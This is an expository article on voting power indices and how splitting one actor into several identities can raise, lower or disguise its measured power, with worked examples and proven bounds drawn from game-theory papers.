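# Splitting identities to distort or evade per-agent measures of power

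## What does it mean to measure the power of an agent, and to split one?

Voting power is the ability of a member of a decision-making body to affect its decisions. Game theorists and political scientists measure it with power indices, formulas that take a body's voting rule as input and return one number per member. They have applied these indices to the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund. Many other measures of influence also give each agent one number, such as a shareholder's percentage of a company, a firm's share of a market or an account's reputation score on a trading site.

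Each of these measures counts some unit, here called an identity, such as a voter, an account, a firm or a node in a network. An identity's controller is the person, organisation or AI system that decides what it does. The usual assumption is that each identity has its own controller. But an actor with a hundred votes can often register them under one name or split them among five. Many measures give different results for the two arrangements, even though the actor controls a hundred votes in both.

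### Why power differs from weight

*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) starts with a council of three members who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. The first member has more than three times as many votes as the third, but all three have equal power because no member has a majority alone and any two have one together.

A weighted voting game, written [q; w1, ..., wn], is the standard model of such a council. Player i has weight wi, and a group of players wins if its weights add up to at least the quota q. Napel's council can be written as [50.1; 48, 37, 15] or [2; 1, 1, 1], because the same groups win in both. The weights only encode which groups win, so a power index is computed from those groups.

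The game [51; 50, 49, 1], which Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, calls famous, is small enough to work through by hand. Name the players A, B and C, in order of weight. A wins with the help of either of the others. B and C together have 50 votes, one short. (The game [3; 2, 1, 1] encodes the same rule and makes the position of B and C more obvious.)

A player is pivotal when joining a losing group turns it into a winning one. A player's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all orderings of the players in which that player is pivotal. Three players can line up in six orders. In the order ABC, B brings the total from 50 to 99, so B is pivotal. In ACB, C's single vote brings the total to 51, so C is pivotal. In the other four orders (BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA), the total stays below 51 until A joins, so A is pivotal. A's index is 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each.

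In symbols, let v(S) be 1 if the group S wins and 0 if it loses. For an ordering π of the n players, let Sπ(i) be the group of players ahead of player i. The index is then

φi = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orderings π, of [v(Sπ(i) ∪ {i}) − v(Sπ(i))].

The bracket equals 1 when i is pivotal and 0 otherwise. Every ordering has exactly one pivotal player, so the indices of all players add up to 1.

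The two Banzhaf indices ignore order and count groups. For each player, list every group that the others could form and ask whether the player would be pivotal for it. A faces four possible groups: nobody, B alone, C alone, and B with C. A turns all of them except the first into winners, which makes three pivotal cases. B has one pivotal case, the group consisting of A alone: B and C together fall short, and A and C win without B. C also has one, for the same reason. Write ηi for a player's number of pivotal cases. The absolute Banzhaf index divides by the number of groups the other players can form:

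ψi = ηi / 2^(n−1).

The normalised Banzhaf index divides by everybody's pivotal cases added together:

βi = ηi / (η1 + ... + ηn).

| Player | Weight | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| B | 49 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 |

On all three indices, the player with 49 votes has exactly the same power as the player with one vote, while A, with only one vote more than B, has three or four times B's power. The gap between weight and power can be arbitrarily large. In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) give the example of a game with quota T and two players of weights T−1 and 1. Neither player can pass anything without the other, so they have equal power however large T is.

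The absolute index ψi is the probability that voter i's vote settles the result if every other voter decides by tossing a fair coin. Under the same assumption, the result matches voter i's vote with probability 1/2 + ψi/2, which is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for each of B and C.

Dividing by the sum of everybody's pivotal cases does more than change the scale of an index. In a committee of three equal members, each member's absolute index is 1/4 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule. The Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices are 1/3 in both cases, because they measure only relative power. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, give a case where the two Banzhaf indices move in opposite directions. When [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], the first voter's absolute index rises from 1/4 to 3/8, while the normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The voter is decisive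 more often, but the total over all voters has grown faster. Comparing normalised indices across different games can therefore give the wrong direction of change, and splitting an identity always produces a different game because it adds a player.

### Splitting, merging and Sybil attacks

Splitting means dividing one actor's weight or resources among several identities that it controls. The controller's measured total is the sum of the values that a measure gives to those identities. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which splitting raises this total. In the game [6; 2, 2, 2], the quota is 6 and each of the three players has weight 2, so all three must agree and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If the third player splits into two identities of weight 1, the game becomes [6; 2, 2, 1, 1]. All four identities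 must now agree, so each has an index of 1/4, and the third player's measured total rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

The same example in reverse is a case of merging, in which several players become one player with their combined weight. The two light players lose by merging, because their combined power falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Annexation changes the game in the same way, but one player takes over another's weight, and the comparison covers only that player's power before and after. In this example the annexing player gains, going from 1/4 to 1/3.

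Political scientists noticed the effect first. Steven Brams argued in 1975 that when two voters form a permanent bloc, it should have at least as much power as the two had combined, and cases where it has less became known as the "paradox of size". (Aziz and colleagues also credit a 1973 work by Lloyd Shapley.) According to Laruelle and Valenciano's *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* (2005), Felsenthal and Machover held that one should expect only that a bloc has at least the power of its strongest member, and they kept the name "bloc paradox" for violations of that. The merger in [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] is paradoxical by Brams's standard but not by theirs, because the bloc's power of 1/3 is less than its members' combined 1/2 but more than the 1/4 each had alone.

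The idea of splitting as a deliberate manoeuvre comes from research on internet auctions. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies bidders who bid under several identifiers, such as e-mail addresses, when the auctioneer does not know which identifiers belong together. In the auction it examines, each winner pays the loss that its presence causes to the other bidders. Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival wants only the pair, at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12, which is what the rival would otherwise have gained. If the bidder instead uses two names, each bidding 7 for one good, both names win. Without the first name, the rival would win and gain 12. With it, the second name gains 7. The first name pays the difference, 5, and so does the second, so the bidder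 gets the same goods for 10.

Bachrach and Elkind (2008) applied the idea to weighted voting in *Divide and Conquer*, which was, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of it in that setting. Splitting has also been called "false-name manipulation" since then. It can also happen offline. Aziz and colleagues describe a political party that splits in two before an election and chooses the two platforms to influence how its supporters, and hence its seats, divide between them.

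A closely related practice in computer security is the Sybil attack, in which one participant forges multiple identities. Douceur used this term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which describes networks that protect a file or a computation by giving copies to several remote participants. The protection fails if those participants are secretly the same entity. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, which refers to *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur argued that such attacks are practically always possible without a central authority to certify identities.

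When a player in a weighted voting game splits, the parts together have exactly the votes that the whole had. In a Sybil attack, however, each new identity brings the attacker another vote, or another copy of the file, if the system gives one to every identity. The attacker then gains real control as well as a different score.

### Two ways a measure can fail

The first failure is that splitting changes the measured total, in a way that depends on the index and the quota. Aziz and colleagues take three players of weight 2 and split the third into two identities of weight 1, under three different quotas. The table below gives their results for the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices, along with values for the absolute index, which follow from the same pivotal cases. Each cell shows the third player's value before the split and its measured total afterwards.

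| Quota | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/3 → 1/6 | 1/3 → 1/4 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

At quota 6 the third player had a veto, and after the split each of its identities has one. The second veto adds nothing to what the controller can block, but it raises the controller's total on both indices that sum to 1. This gain is modest, since a split in two can nearly double a player's index but can't do more than that. At quota 5 the split lowers the controller's total on those indices. The two heavy players now need only one of the light identities, so the light ones can substitute for each other, and each is pivotal in just 2 of the 24 possible orderings. At quota 4 nothing changes. The absolute index is the same before and after the split in all three rows.

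That stability does not prevent the second failure, in which the total is unchanged but every identity stays within a per-identity cap, a rule that no single identity may exceed a given value. Suppose a company's charter forbids any shareholder to hold more than 5% of the stock, and an investor with 40% moves the holding into ten accounts of 4% each. Every account complies, and the investor still casts 40% of the votes. In general, if splitting leaves a controller's measured total T unchanged and the cap is c, then T/c equal identities, rounded up, are enough to comply, which is eight in this example. A better index would not fix this, because the total was already measured correctly. The problem is that the limit applies to each identity separately, and fixing it requires knowing which identities have the same controller.

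The two failures can also occur together. With quota 6 and a cap of 0.3 on the Shapley–Shubik index, the undivided third player exceeds the cap with an index of 1/3. After it splits, its two identities are each under the cap at 1/4, but their indices add up to 1/2.

### Influence and the share of the spoils

Whether a changed total does any harm depends on what the index is supposed to measure, and the founders of the subject disagreed about that. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish I-power, a voter's influence over whether proposals pass, from P-power, the share of a fixed prize that a voter can expect when the winners divide it.

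Influence is the older concern. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, worried that large states voting as blocs would have more influence than they were due, and tried to calculate how much more. The geneticist Lionel Penrose defined what is in effect the absolute Banzhaf index in 1946, but his work was forgotten, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) used game theory instead, treating voters as players who seek a payoff that they share out. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that a legislature does not usually work like that, because a bill has its own consequences for everybody and the winning side cannot divide them up. A later derivation also obtains the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence, but Felsenthal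 and Machover point out that it assumes, in effect, voters who behave like clones.

Splitting weight does not change a controller's influence as long as the identities vote together. In the earlier example with quota 5, the split game is [5; 2, 2, 1, 1]. If one controller directs both light identities, no group containing exactly one of them ever forms, so the game is still effectively [5; 2, 2, 2] and the controller is decisive exactly as often as before. Yet the controller's total Shapley–Shubik index has halved, because the formula includes orderings in which one light identity has joined and the other is still undecided. As a measure of the controller's influence, the new figure is wrong. Gafni and colleagues accept that splitting may not matter for influence, and argue that false-name manipulation is of interest for what they call rent extraction, such as a party's success in winning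 budget money or regulation for the groups it represents.

When power means a share of the spoils, a higher index may be worth money. If a group of firms or software agents divides its joint earnings by the Shapley–Shubik index, the third player in [6; 2, 2, 2] collects a third of the earnings under one name and half under two, at the others' expense. Shapley and Shubik came close to this idea in a 1954 footnote. They observed that when two equally large shareholders face many small ones, the small holders have more power per share, which suggested to them that such a situation is "highly unstable". They did not mention false names, but a large holder who expects a payout in proportion to power would have an obvious reason to split into several small ones.

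The extent of such gains outside formal schemes is less certain. An institution that pays by an index creates them by its own rule. Parties bargaining over a coalition do not consult an index, so the index is only a prediction of what they will get. Felsenthal and Machover are critical of the theory behind that prediction because they find every known bargaining model for games of this kind with more than two players unrealistic or unconvincing for at least some of the games it is meant to cover.

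## How much can splitting raise an actor's measured power?

The effect of a split depends on how many votes the other players are short of the quota. In the three games from Aziz and colleagues with weights 2, 2 and 2, splitting one player in two raised its combined measured power when the other two players were two votes short (quota 6), lowered it when they were one vote short (quota 5) and left it unchanged when they could win without the split player (quota 4).

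The choice of index matters too. A fourth game from the same paper, [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], has one player with two votes and four players with one vote each, and a group needs five of the six votes to win. The heavy player is pivotal when it comes fourth or fifth in an ordering of the five players, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 2/5. If it splits into two identities with one vote each, all six identities have an index of 1/6, so its total falls to 1/3.

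By contrast, the split raises the heavy player's normalised Banzhaf index. Before the split, the heavy player is pivotal for the five groups that contain at least three of the single-vote players, and each single-vote player is pivotal for three groups. After the split, each of the six identities is pivotal for the five groups made up of four of the other five identities.

| [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | Before the split | After the split |
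|---|---|---|
| Controller's pivotal cases | 5 | 10 |
| Pivotal cases of the other four players together | 12 | 20 |
| Controller's normalised Banzhaf total | 5/17 (0.29) | 10/30 (0.33) |
| Controller's Shapley–Shubik total | 2/5 (0.40) | 1/3 (0.33) |

The disagreement between the two indices grows with the number of players. Aziz and colleagues generalise the example to [n; 2, 1, ..., 1] with n − 1 single-vote players. For n = 100, the split lowers the controller's Shapley–Shubik total by 1 per cent, from 0.0200 to 0.0198, and raises its normalised Banzhaf total by 94 per cent, from 0.0102 to 0.0198.

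### The limit for two identities

Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a player who splits in two can multiply their total power by at most 2n/(n+1), where n is the number of players before the split. The proof compares the orderings of the players before and after the split.

Suppose player X splits into X′ and X″, and the other n − 1 players are lined up in some order. X can enter this line at n places. If one of the parts enters at some place and is pivotal there, those of the n − 1 players ahead of that place must have less than the quota, because otherwise the group would already have won. They must also reach the quota if X's full weight joins them, because X′ and X″ together weigh no more than X did. So the undivided X would have been pivotal at the same place, and splitting never creates a new pivotal place.

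A split can, however, change how many orderings make use of the place. At least one part stands there in the following cases:

- Both parts stand there, in either order, which gives 2 orderings.
- X′ stands there and X″ stands at one of the other n − 1 places, which gives n − 1 orderings.
- X″ stands there and X′ stands elsewhere, which gives another n − 1.

That makes 2n orderings for each ordering in which X was pivotal. If X's index was φ, then X was pivotal in φ × n! orderings, so its parts are pivotal in at most 2n × φ × n! of the (n+1)! orderings of the new game. Dividing one by the other gives

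φ(X′) + φ(X″) ≤ [2n/(n+1)] × φ(X).

Unanimity games, in which the quota equals the total weight, reach this limit. The last player in an ordering is always pivotal, so X is pivotal only when it comes last. After the split, one of X's parts is pivotal in all 2n orderings that place at least one part after every other player. In [2n; 2, ..., 2] with n players, X has an index of 1/n before the split, and its two parts together have 2/(n+1) afterwards. With three players, the index rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in [6; 2, 2, 2], a factor of 3/2. The factor approaches 2 as the number of players grows.

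The limit on gains from splitting also limits losses from merging. In *Bounds on Manipulation by Merging in Weighted Voting Games*, Lasisi and Lasisi prove that two players who merge keep at least n/(2(n−1)) of their combined Shapley–Shubik index, where n is now the number of players before the merger. For [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] this fraction is 2/3, and the two players with weight 1 keep exactly that much when their combined index falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

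For the normalised Banzhaf index, the corresponding factor is 2. Aziz and colleagues proved this by showing that the two parts together have exactly twice as many pivotal cases as the undivided player X. To see why, take a group C of other players for which X is pivotal, and let g be the number of votes C needs to reach the quota. Let X′ be the lighter part, or either part if they are equal.

- If g is no more than the weight of X′, each part is pivotal for C on its own. Once one part has joined, the group has already won and the other part adds nothing.
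- If g is more than the weight of X′ but no more than that of X″, then X″ is pivotal for C and also for C together with X′. X′ is never pivotal.
- If g is more than the weight of X″, neither part is enough alone, and each is pivotal for C together with the other.

Each group for which X was pivotal yields exactly two pivotal cases. The other groups yield none, because they either win without either part or fall short even with both.

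The extra identity also doubles the number of groups that the other players can form, from 2^(n−1) to 2^n. The two doublings cancel in the absolute Banzhaf index, so splitting in two never changes a controller's total. This is why the total stayed constant in all three rows of the earlier table.

The normalised index can still change, because its denominator includes everybody else. Any other player keeps at least the pivotal cases it had: wherever X was in the group, put both parts, and wherever X was absent, leave both out. Let η be X's original number of pivotal cases and R the total for all the other players. After the split the controller has 2η and the others have at least R, so

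β(X′) + β(X″) ≤ 2η/(2η + R) ≤ 2η/(η + R) = 2β(X).

In the family [n; 2, 1, ..., 1], the controller's gain can be arbitrarily close to a factor of 2. Since the controller's absolute total is unchanged, any gain on the normalised index comes entirely from a fall in the other players' absolute indices. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], each single-vote player's absolute index falls from 3/16 to 5/32, while the controller's total stays at 5/16.

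### More than two identities

An actor that can create two identities can often create more, and then the factor of 2 no longer holds. In the game [30; 10, 10, 10], all three players must agree, and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If one player splits into ten identities with one vote each, all twelve identities must agree, and each has an index of 1/12. That player's combined index is then 10/12, two and a half times what it was. The other two players fall from 1/3 to 1/12 each, although each still has a veto. The normalised Banzhaf index gives the same figures, because it also gives every player in a unanimity game an equal share.

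In a unanimity game with more than one player, splitting always raises a player's measured power, and splitting into more identities always raises it further. But Aziz and colleagues point out that every player has the same incentive. If all three players in the example split into ten identities each, each controls ten of the thirty and is back at 1/3. The gain therefore goes to whoever splits first or can create the most identities.

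In other games, extra identities can undo a gain. In [6; 5, 5], a player who splits into any two whole-number parts goes from 1/2 to 2/3, but one who splits into five drops to 1/6.

Lasisi and Allan (2016), in *False‐Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games*, give upper and lower limits on both indices for splits into more than two identities, and their experiments found profitable splits of this kind under both. Morozov's (2017) master's thesis, *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of a Quota on Manipulations*, lists upper limits for a split into k identities and attributes them to 2013 work by Lasisi. The listed factor is kn/(n+k−1) for the Shapley–Shubik index, which is correct, and k for the normalised Banzhaf index, which fails at k = 3.

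The Shapley–Shubik limit follows from the same insertion argument as before, with a different count. If a part is pivotal at some place, the undivided player would have been pivotal there too. With k parts, there are k × n × (n+1) × ... × (n+k−2) ways to insert them so that at least one stands at a given place. Dividing by the number of orderings of the enlarged game, and comparing the result with the undivided player's index, shows that splitting can raise the index by a factor of at most kn/(n+k−1), which is 2n/(n+1) for k = 2. For n = 3 and k = 10 the limit is 30/12, or 2.5, so the split in [30; 10, 10, 10] reaches the maximum for splitting a player into ten in a three-player game.

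This factor is always less than both k and n. A player in a three-player game therefore cannot triple its Shapley–Shubik index, however many identities it creates. In a game with a thousand players, the factor is close to k for small k, so each additional identity could in the worst case add almost the player's original index again.

The Banzhaf case is harder because the equation behind the factor of 2 holds only for two parts. If one player owns all three votes in a body with a quota of 2, that player is always pivotal and has an absolute index of 1. If the player splits into three identities with one vote each, each identity is pivotal when exactly one of the other two is in the group. This has probability 1/2, so the three indices add up to 3/2. The total can exceed 1 because it is a sum of probabilities and not itself a probability.

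In a larger game, splitting into three identities exceeds the supposed limit of 3. The quota is 7,003, and the game has one player with 6,003 votes, a rival with 3,001 votes and 2,000 players with one vote each. The largest player splits into three identities with 2,001 votes each.

| | One identity | Three identities |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's absolute Banzhaf total | 0.754 | 0.941 |
| Rival's absolute index | 0.246 | 0.436 |
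| Absolute total of the 2,000 small players | 8.920 | 2.230 |
| Controller's normalised Banzhaf total | 0.076 | 0.261 |

The normalised total rises by a factor of about 3.4, mostly because the small players' indices fall. A small player is pivotal only when all 6,003 of the controller's votes are in the group, the rival is out, and exactly 999 of the other 1,999 small players are in. When the controller is one player, the first two conditions hold together in a quarter of all groups. When it is three, the formula assumes that each identity joins or stays out independently, with equal probability, so the two conditions hold together in only one group in sixteen. The small players' indices therefore fall by three quarters, even though the controller's three identities will always be in or out together.

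Splitting into three identities can multiply a player's measured power by at most 6. Three parts can join a group in six orders, and each order has one pivotal part, so each of the original player's pivotal cases turns into at most six. Every other player keeps at least as many pivotal cases as before, as in the proof for two identities. The rest of that proof then holds with 6 in place of 2.

These are all worst cases, and ordinary gains are much smaller. In Morozov's example, [12; 6, 5, 4, 4, 3], the player with three votes splits into three players with one vote each. Its Shapley–Shubik total rises from 0.167 to 0.171, a gain of about 3 per cent, although the limit would allow it to more than double. Morozov also simulated random games with 5 to 20 players and quotas from 50 to 95 per cent of the total weight, mostly with splits into two. On average, a randomly chosen split slightly lowered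 the controller's Shapley–Shubik total. Because a manipulator would not choose at random, this average is a better guide to how often accidental splits distort the index than to how much a deliberate split could gain.

### Limits set by an actor's weight

The limits above compare a controller's total power after a split with its index before the split. They give little indication of how far that total can be from the controller's weight, because the index may already have been far from proportional to weight. Gafni and colleagues instead compare power with weight, and they allow any number of players to split at once, each in any way.

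The model has "small" players, who have one vote each and cannot split, and "big" players, who each have a larger whole number of votes. If the big players have combined weight W and there are m small players, the big players' share of the weight is W/(m+W). The main theorem is that the big players' joint Shapley–Shubik index is at most twice this share. Splitting does not change W or m, so the same limit applies to the combined index of all the big players' identities, however they split.

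The proof works from the side of the small players. It shows that a single small player has an index of at least

(m − W) / (m(m + W)).

If W is larger than m, the lower bound is negative and the claim is trivial. The proof is by induction on the quota. If someone other than a given small player comes first in the ordering, and their weight a is less than the quota, the remaining players form a smaller game whose quota is lower by a, where the inequality already holds. Averaging over everyone who might come first gives the inequality for the original game. The m small players together then have at least (m − W)/(m + W) of the power, so the big players have at most 2W/(m + W), which is twice their share of the total weight.

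One big player among small ones can come arbitrarily close to the limit. This happens when the big player has k votes, k − 1 small players have one vote each, and the quota is k. The big player then has all the power with barely more than half of the votes, because it can win alone and the others cannot win without it.

Splitting can multiply a player's index by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a big player has k votes, k small players have one vote each, and the quota is 2k. Everyone must then agree, so the big player's index is only 1/(k+1), although it holds half the votes. If it splits into k single-vote players, their combined index is 1/2. For k = 99 that is a 50-fold gain, but it only brings the controller's index up to its share of the votes. When there is only one big player, it can gain this much only if its index started far below its share of the weight.

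A lone big player can always secure its proportional share by splitting into single votes, because every identity in the game then has one vote and equal power. By the theorem, no other split can give it more than double that share. This limit is fairly reassuring for a designer who pays out by the Shapley–Shubik index in a body with one large holder and many small ones, because a large holder with 5 per cent of the votes cannot collect more than 10 per cent of the money, however many identities it uses.

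The guarantee is weaker when there are several large holders, because it applies only to their joint total. In [30; 10, 10, 10] all three players are big and together hold all the weight, so the limit on their joint power is 2, which rules nothing out because total power is 1. If one player splits into ten identities, its gain comes entirely from the other two. Gafni and colleagues also give a limit for an individual actor, equal to its weight divided by the number of identities in the game. An identity of weight a, inserted into an ordering of the others, is pivotal only where the votes ahead of it come to one of the a values just below the quota. Each step along the ordering adds at least one vote, so this can happen at no more than a positions. There are as many positions as identities in the game, so adding up over the actor's identities gives the limit. For the ten-way split the limit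 is 10/12, exactly what the splitter gets. For a two-way split by the same player it is 10/4, which again rules nothing out.

The limit of twice the weight depends on the index. Gafni and colleagues prove that under the Deegan–Packel index, the big players' joint power is at most three times their share of the weight. This index looks only at winning groups in which every member is necessary, treats all such groups as equally likely, and divides the credit for each equally among its members. The worst example in the paper comes close to a factor of two, so the true maximum is between two and three.

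Neither version of the Banzhaf index has such a limit. The paper's example has one big player with 2k votes, k^1.5 small players with one vote each, and a quota of half the total votes. For k = 1,600, the big player has 3,200 votes, the 64,000 small players have one each, and the quota is 33,600. The big player therefore holds 1/21 of the votes, just under 5 per cent.

The big player is pivotal whenever between 30,400 and 33,599 small players are in the group. Under the Banzhaf index, each small player in effect joins with probability 1/2, so the number in the group has a mean of 32,000 and a standard deviation of about 126. Both ends of the pivotal range are more than twelve standard deviations from the mean, so the big player is almost always pivotal and any one small player almost never is. The big player's absolute and normalised Banzhaf indices are therefore both approximately 1, which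 is 21 times its share of the weight. This ratio grows without limit as k increases. The same player's Shapley–Shubik index is 3,200/64,001, or 5 per cent, because in a random ordering the number of small players ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 64,000.

The big player in this example has not split, and if it split into single votes, it would lose nearly all its measured power, since its total would drop to 1/21. But the example shows that when money is divided by the normalised Banzhaf index, a small share of the votes does not guarantee a small payout, whether an actor appears under one name or many.

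Gafni and colleagues also conjecture that no combination of splits can reduce the big players' joint Shapley–Shubik index below half its original value, though an individual big player can lose far more than half. The theorem proves this for the case where all big players split into single votes, because their joint index then equals their share of the weight. The conjecture is unproven for partial splits.

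The evidence for the conjecture is an exhaustive computer search of games with fewer than 25 small players and a combined big-player weight below 25. It covered 5,833,920 games and about 1.25 billion pairs of a game and a way of splitting it. In the worst case, the big players' joint index fell by a factor of 1.958, just under 2, and in the best case it rose by a factor of 12.5. Each extreme matches one of the two simple families described above, with one big player of 24 votes. With 23 small players and a quota of 24, full splitting reduces the big player's index from 1 to 24/47. With 24 small players and a quota of 48, full splitting raises it from 1/25 to 1/2. Most pairs had a factor close to 1. The search rules out a counterexample within these size limits, but it does not directly test bodies with hundreds of votes.

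Even a restricted version of the conjecture has not been proved. Suppose that the small players together have less weight than the quota, the big ones together have more, and everybody lines up in random order. The conjecture implies that the player who crosses the quota is at least as likely to be big as small, because one undivided big player with the same combined weight would have an index of 1.

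The model assumes that an identity can be as small as a single vote, which real institutions often prevent. Gafni and colleagues cite the Israeli parliament, where they put the minimum party size at three seats, so a party with fewer than six cannot split in two. They repeated the search for minimum sizes from 2 to 11, in games where the small players together weighed more than the big ones but less than 25. The big players' joint index never exceeded 1.89 times their share of the weight. This suggests that the limit of two also holds in bodies with a minimum size, though it is unproved there too.

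## Can an actor that holds control split itself and appear weak?

The limits above matter most to an actor whose payoff depends on its power index. Aziz and colleagues consider such an actor, so they count a fall in the index as a loss and warn would-be manipulators to be careful. But if a rule forbids anyone to have more than 10 per cent of the measured power, an actor constrained by it benefits from a split that lowers its index, provided its identities keep acting together. This is an inference from the theorems; the papers on voting games are about payoffs and do not make this claim.

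### A majority in eight pieces

In the game [6; 8, 1, 1, 1], the first player has eight of the eleven votes and needs only six, so it can pass any motion alone, and the other three can't pass one without it. Game theorists call such a player a dictator. All three indices give it a value of 1 and everyone else 0.

Suppose the dictator splits into two identities with four votes each, X′ and X″. The game becomes [6; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1], in which X′ can win with X″ or with two of the small players. When X″ is absent, X′ is pivotal for the four groups that contain two or three small players. When X″ is present, X′ is pivotal for the four groups that contain one small player or none. X′ therefore has eight pivotal cases and, by symmetry, so does X″. A small player is pivotal only if the group contains exactly one large identity and one of the other two small players, which gives four cases. The dictator's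 combined normalised Banzhaf index is 16/28, or 4/7. Each large identity is pivotal in 36 of the 120 orderings, so the dictator's combined Shapley–Shubik index is 72/120, or 0.6.

If the dictator splits into eight identities instead, each of the eleven identities in the game has one vote and an index of 1/11 on the two measures whose values sum to 1 across identities. Each is pivotal for 252 of the 1,024 possible groups of the other ten, the groups with exactly five members.

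| The controller's eight votes | One identity | Two with four votes | Eight with one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, each identity | 1 | 0.300 | 0.091 |
| Shapley–Shubik, total | 1 | 0.600 | 0.727 |
| Normalised Banzhaf, each identity | 1 | 0.286 | 0.091 |
| Normalised Banzhaf, total | 1 | 0.571 | 0.727 |
| Absolute Banzhaf, each identity | 1 | 0.500 | 0.246 |
| Absolute Banzhaf, total | 1 | 1 | 1.969 |

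With eight identities, the controller complies with a 10 per cent cap on either of the first two indices. It still decides every proposal, because a proposal passes if its identities vote yes and fails if they vote no. All eight identities would exceed a cap of 0.1 on the absolute index, but so would the three genuine small players, which have the same index of 0.246 even though their votes never affect the outcome.

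The split into eight is also safer for a controller that must use proxies, such as relatives or shell companies, that might disobey. Six loyal identities are enough to pass anything, so the controller can lose two and keep full control. With only two proxies holding four votes each, it loses full control if either disobeys.

### How far the index can fall

For a split into two identities, Aziz and colleagues prove that the Shapley–Shubik total can fall by a factor of at most (n+1)/2, where n is the number of players before the split. (The theorem as printed has the fraction upside down, but the proof and the paper's summary table have it right.) Take any ordering in which the undivided player X is pivotal, and put X′ and X″ side by side in X's place. One of them must be pivotal, whichever comes first. Each of the φ × n! orderings in which X was pivotal thus yields at least two in the new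 game, which has (n+1)! orderings, so

φ(X′) + φ(X″) ≥ [2/(n+1)] × φ(X).

The game [2n−1; 2, ..., 2] with n players reaches this limit. All n players must agree, so each has a veto and an index of 1/n. If one player splits into two identities with one vote each, a winning group needs at least one of them. Each identity is pivotal only when it comes second to last and the other comes last. With 99 players, the controller's total index falls from 1/99 to 1/4,950, a factor of 50. The controller still has its veto, because nothing passes if both of its identities vote no.

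With more identities, the fall can be just as steep in a game with only two players. In [N+1; N, N], each player needs the other and has an index of 1/2. If one of them splits into N single votes, the undivided player is pivotal unless it comes first, so its index is N/(N+1) and the splitter's total is 1/(N+1). For N = 99, the splitter's total index falls from 1/2 to 1/100, and it again keeps its veto.

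In a more troubling variant of this game, the splitter has complete control. Suppose a company has 101 shares and decides by simple majority. One investor holds 51 shares and a rival holds 50, so the game is [51; 51, 50] and the investor is a dictator. The investor then moves its shares into 51 accounts with one share each. In an ordering of the 52 identities, the rival is pivotal whenever at least one of the accounts, but not all of them, comes before it, which happens in 50 of its 52 possible positions. The rival therefore has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.962, and the investor's accounts have 0.038 between them, even though the rival cannot decide anything.

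The absolute Banzhaf index is no more reliable here, although splitting in two never changes an actor's total. Each account is pivotal only when it alone joins the rival, or when it joins all the other accounts without the rival. The investor's total therefore falls from 1 to 51/2^50, or about 0.00000000000005. An enforcer who knew that the investor owned all 51 accounts and added up their indices would still find almost no power.

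This result depends on the large rival. When all the other players have one vote each, a dictator that splits into single votes has a Shapley–Shubik total equal to its share of the votes, which is more than half. If the conjecture by Gafni and colleagues is true, no other split can bring the total below half either.

The normalised Banzhaf index has no such floor. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, a dictator with 4k votes faces 2k − 1 players with one vote each, and the quota is 3k. The dictator splits into two players with 2k votes each. The game [6; 8, 1, 1, 1] is the case k = 2, and the table gives the totals for larger numbers of players.

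| Players before the split (n = 2k) | Shapley–Shubik total | Normalised Banzhaf total | Absolute Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.201 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.073 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 1 |

For large n the normalised total is roughly √(2π/n). The controller's absolute total doesn't change, so the normalised total falls only because the small players, who had no pivotal cases before the split, now have some. Each is pivotal when exactly one of the two halves is in the group along with k − 1 of the other small players. That is unlikely for any one player, but there are thousands of them, and their indices add up. Aziz and colleagues also prove that a split into two can never reduce the normalised Banzhaf total by more than a factor of n. They leave open whether a reduction by a factor between √(n/2π) and n is possible.

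The Deegan–Packel index, which counts only winning groups without superfluous members, can also fall when a player splits. In an example from Gafni and colleagues, a player with 16 votes faces 16 single-vote players under a quota of 17. The large player has a veto and an index of 1/2. If it splits into two players with 8 votes each, their indices total about 0.10, but together they still have the veto.

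Splitting also often lowers measured power outside these constructed examples. Aziz and colleagues tested two-way splits in random games with 5 to 24 players, whose weights averaged 200. Fewer than 40 per cent of the splits raised the Shapley–Shubik total, and in most settings more than 70 per cent lowered it. But the players in these games had similar weights, so the experiment does not cover actors that start out with a majority.

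### Why the indices miss a bloc

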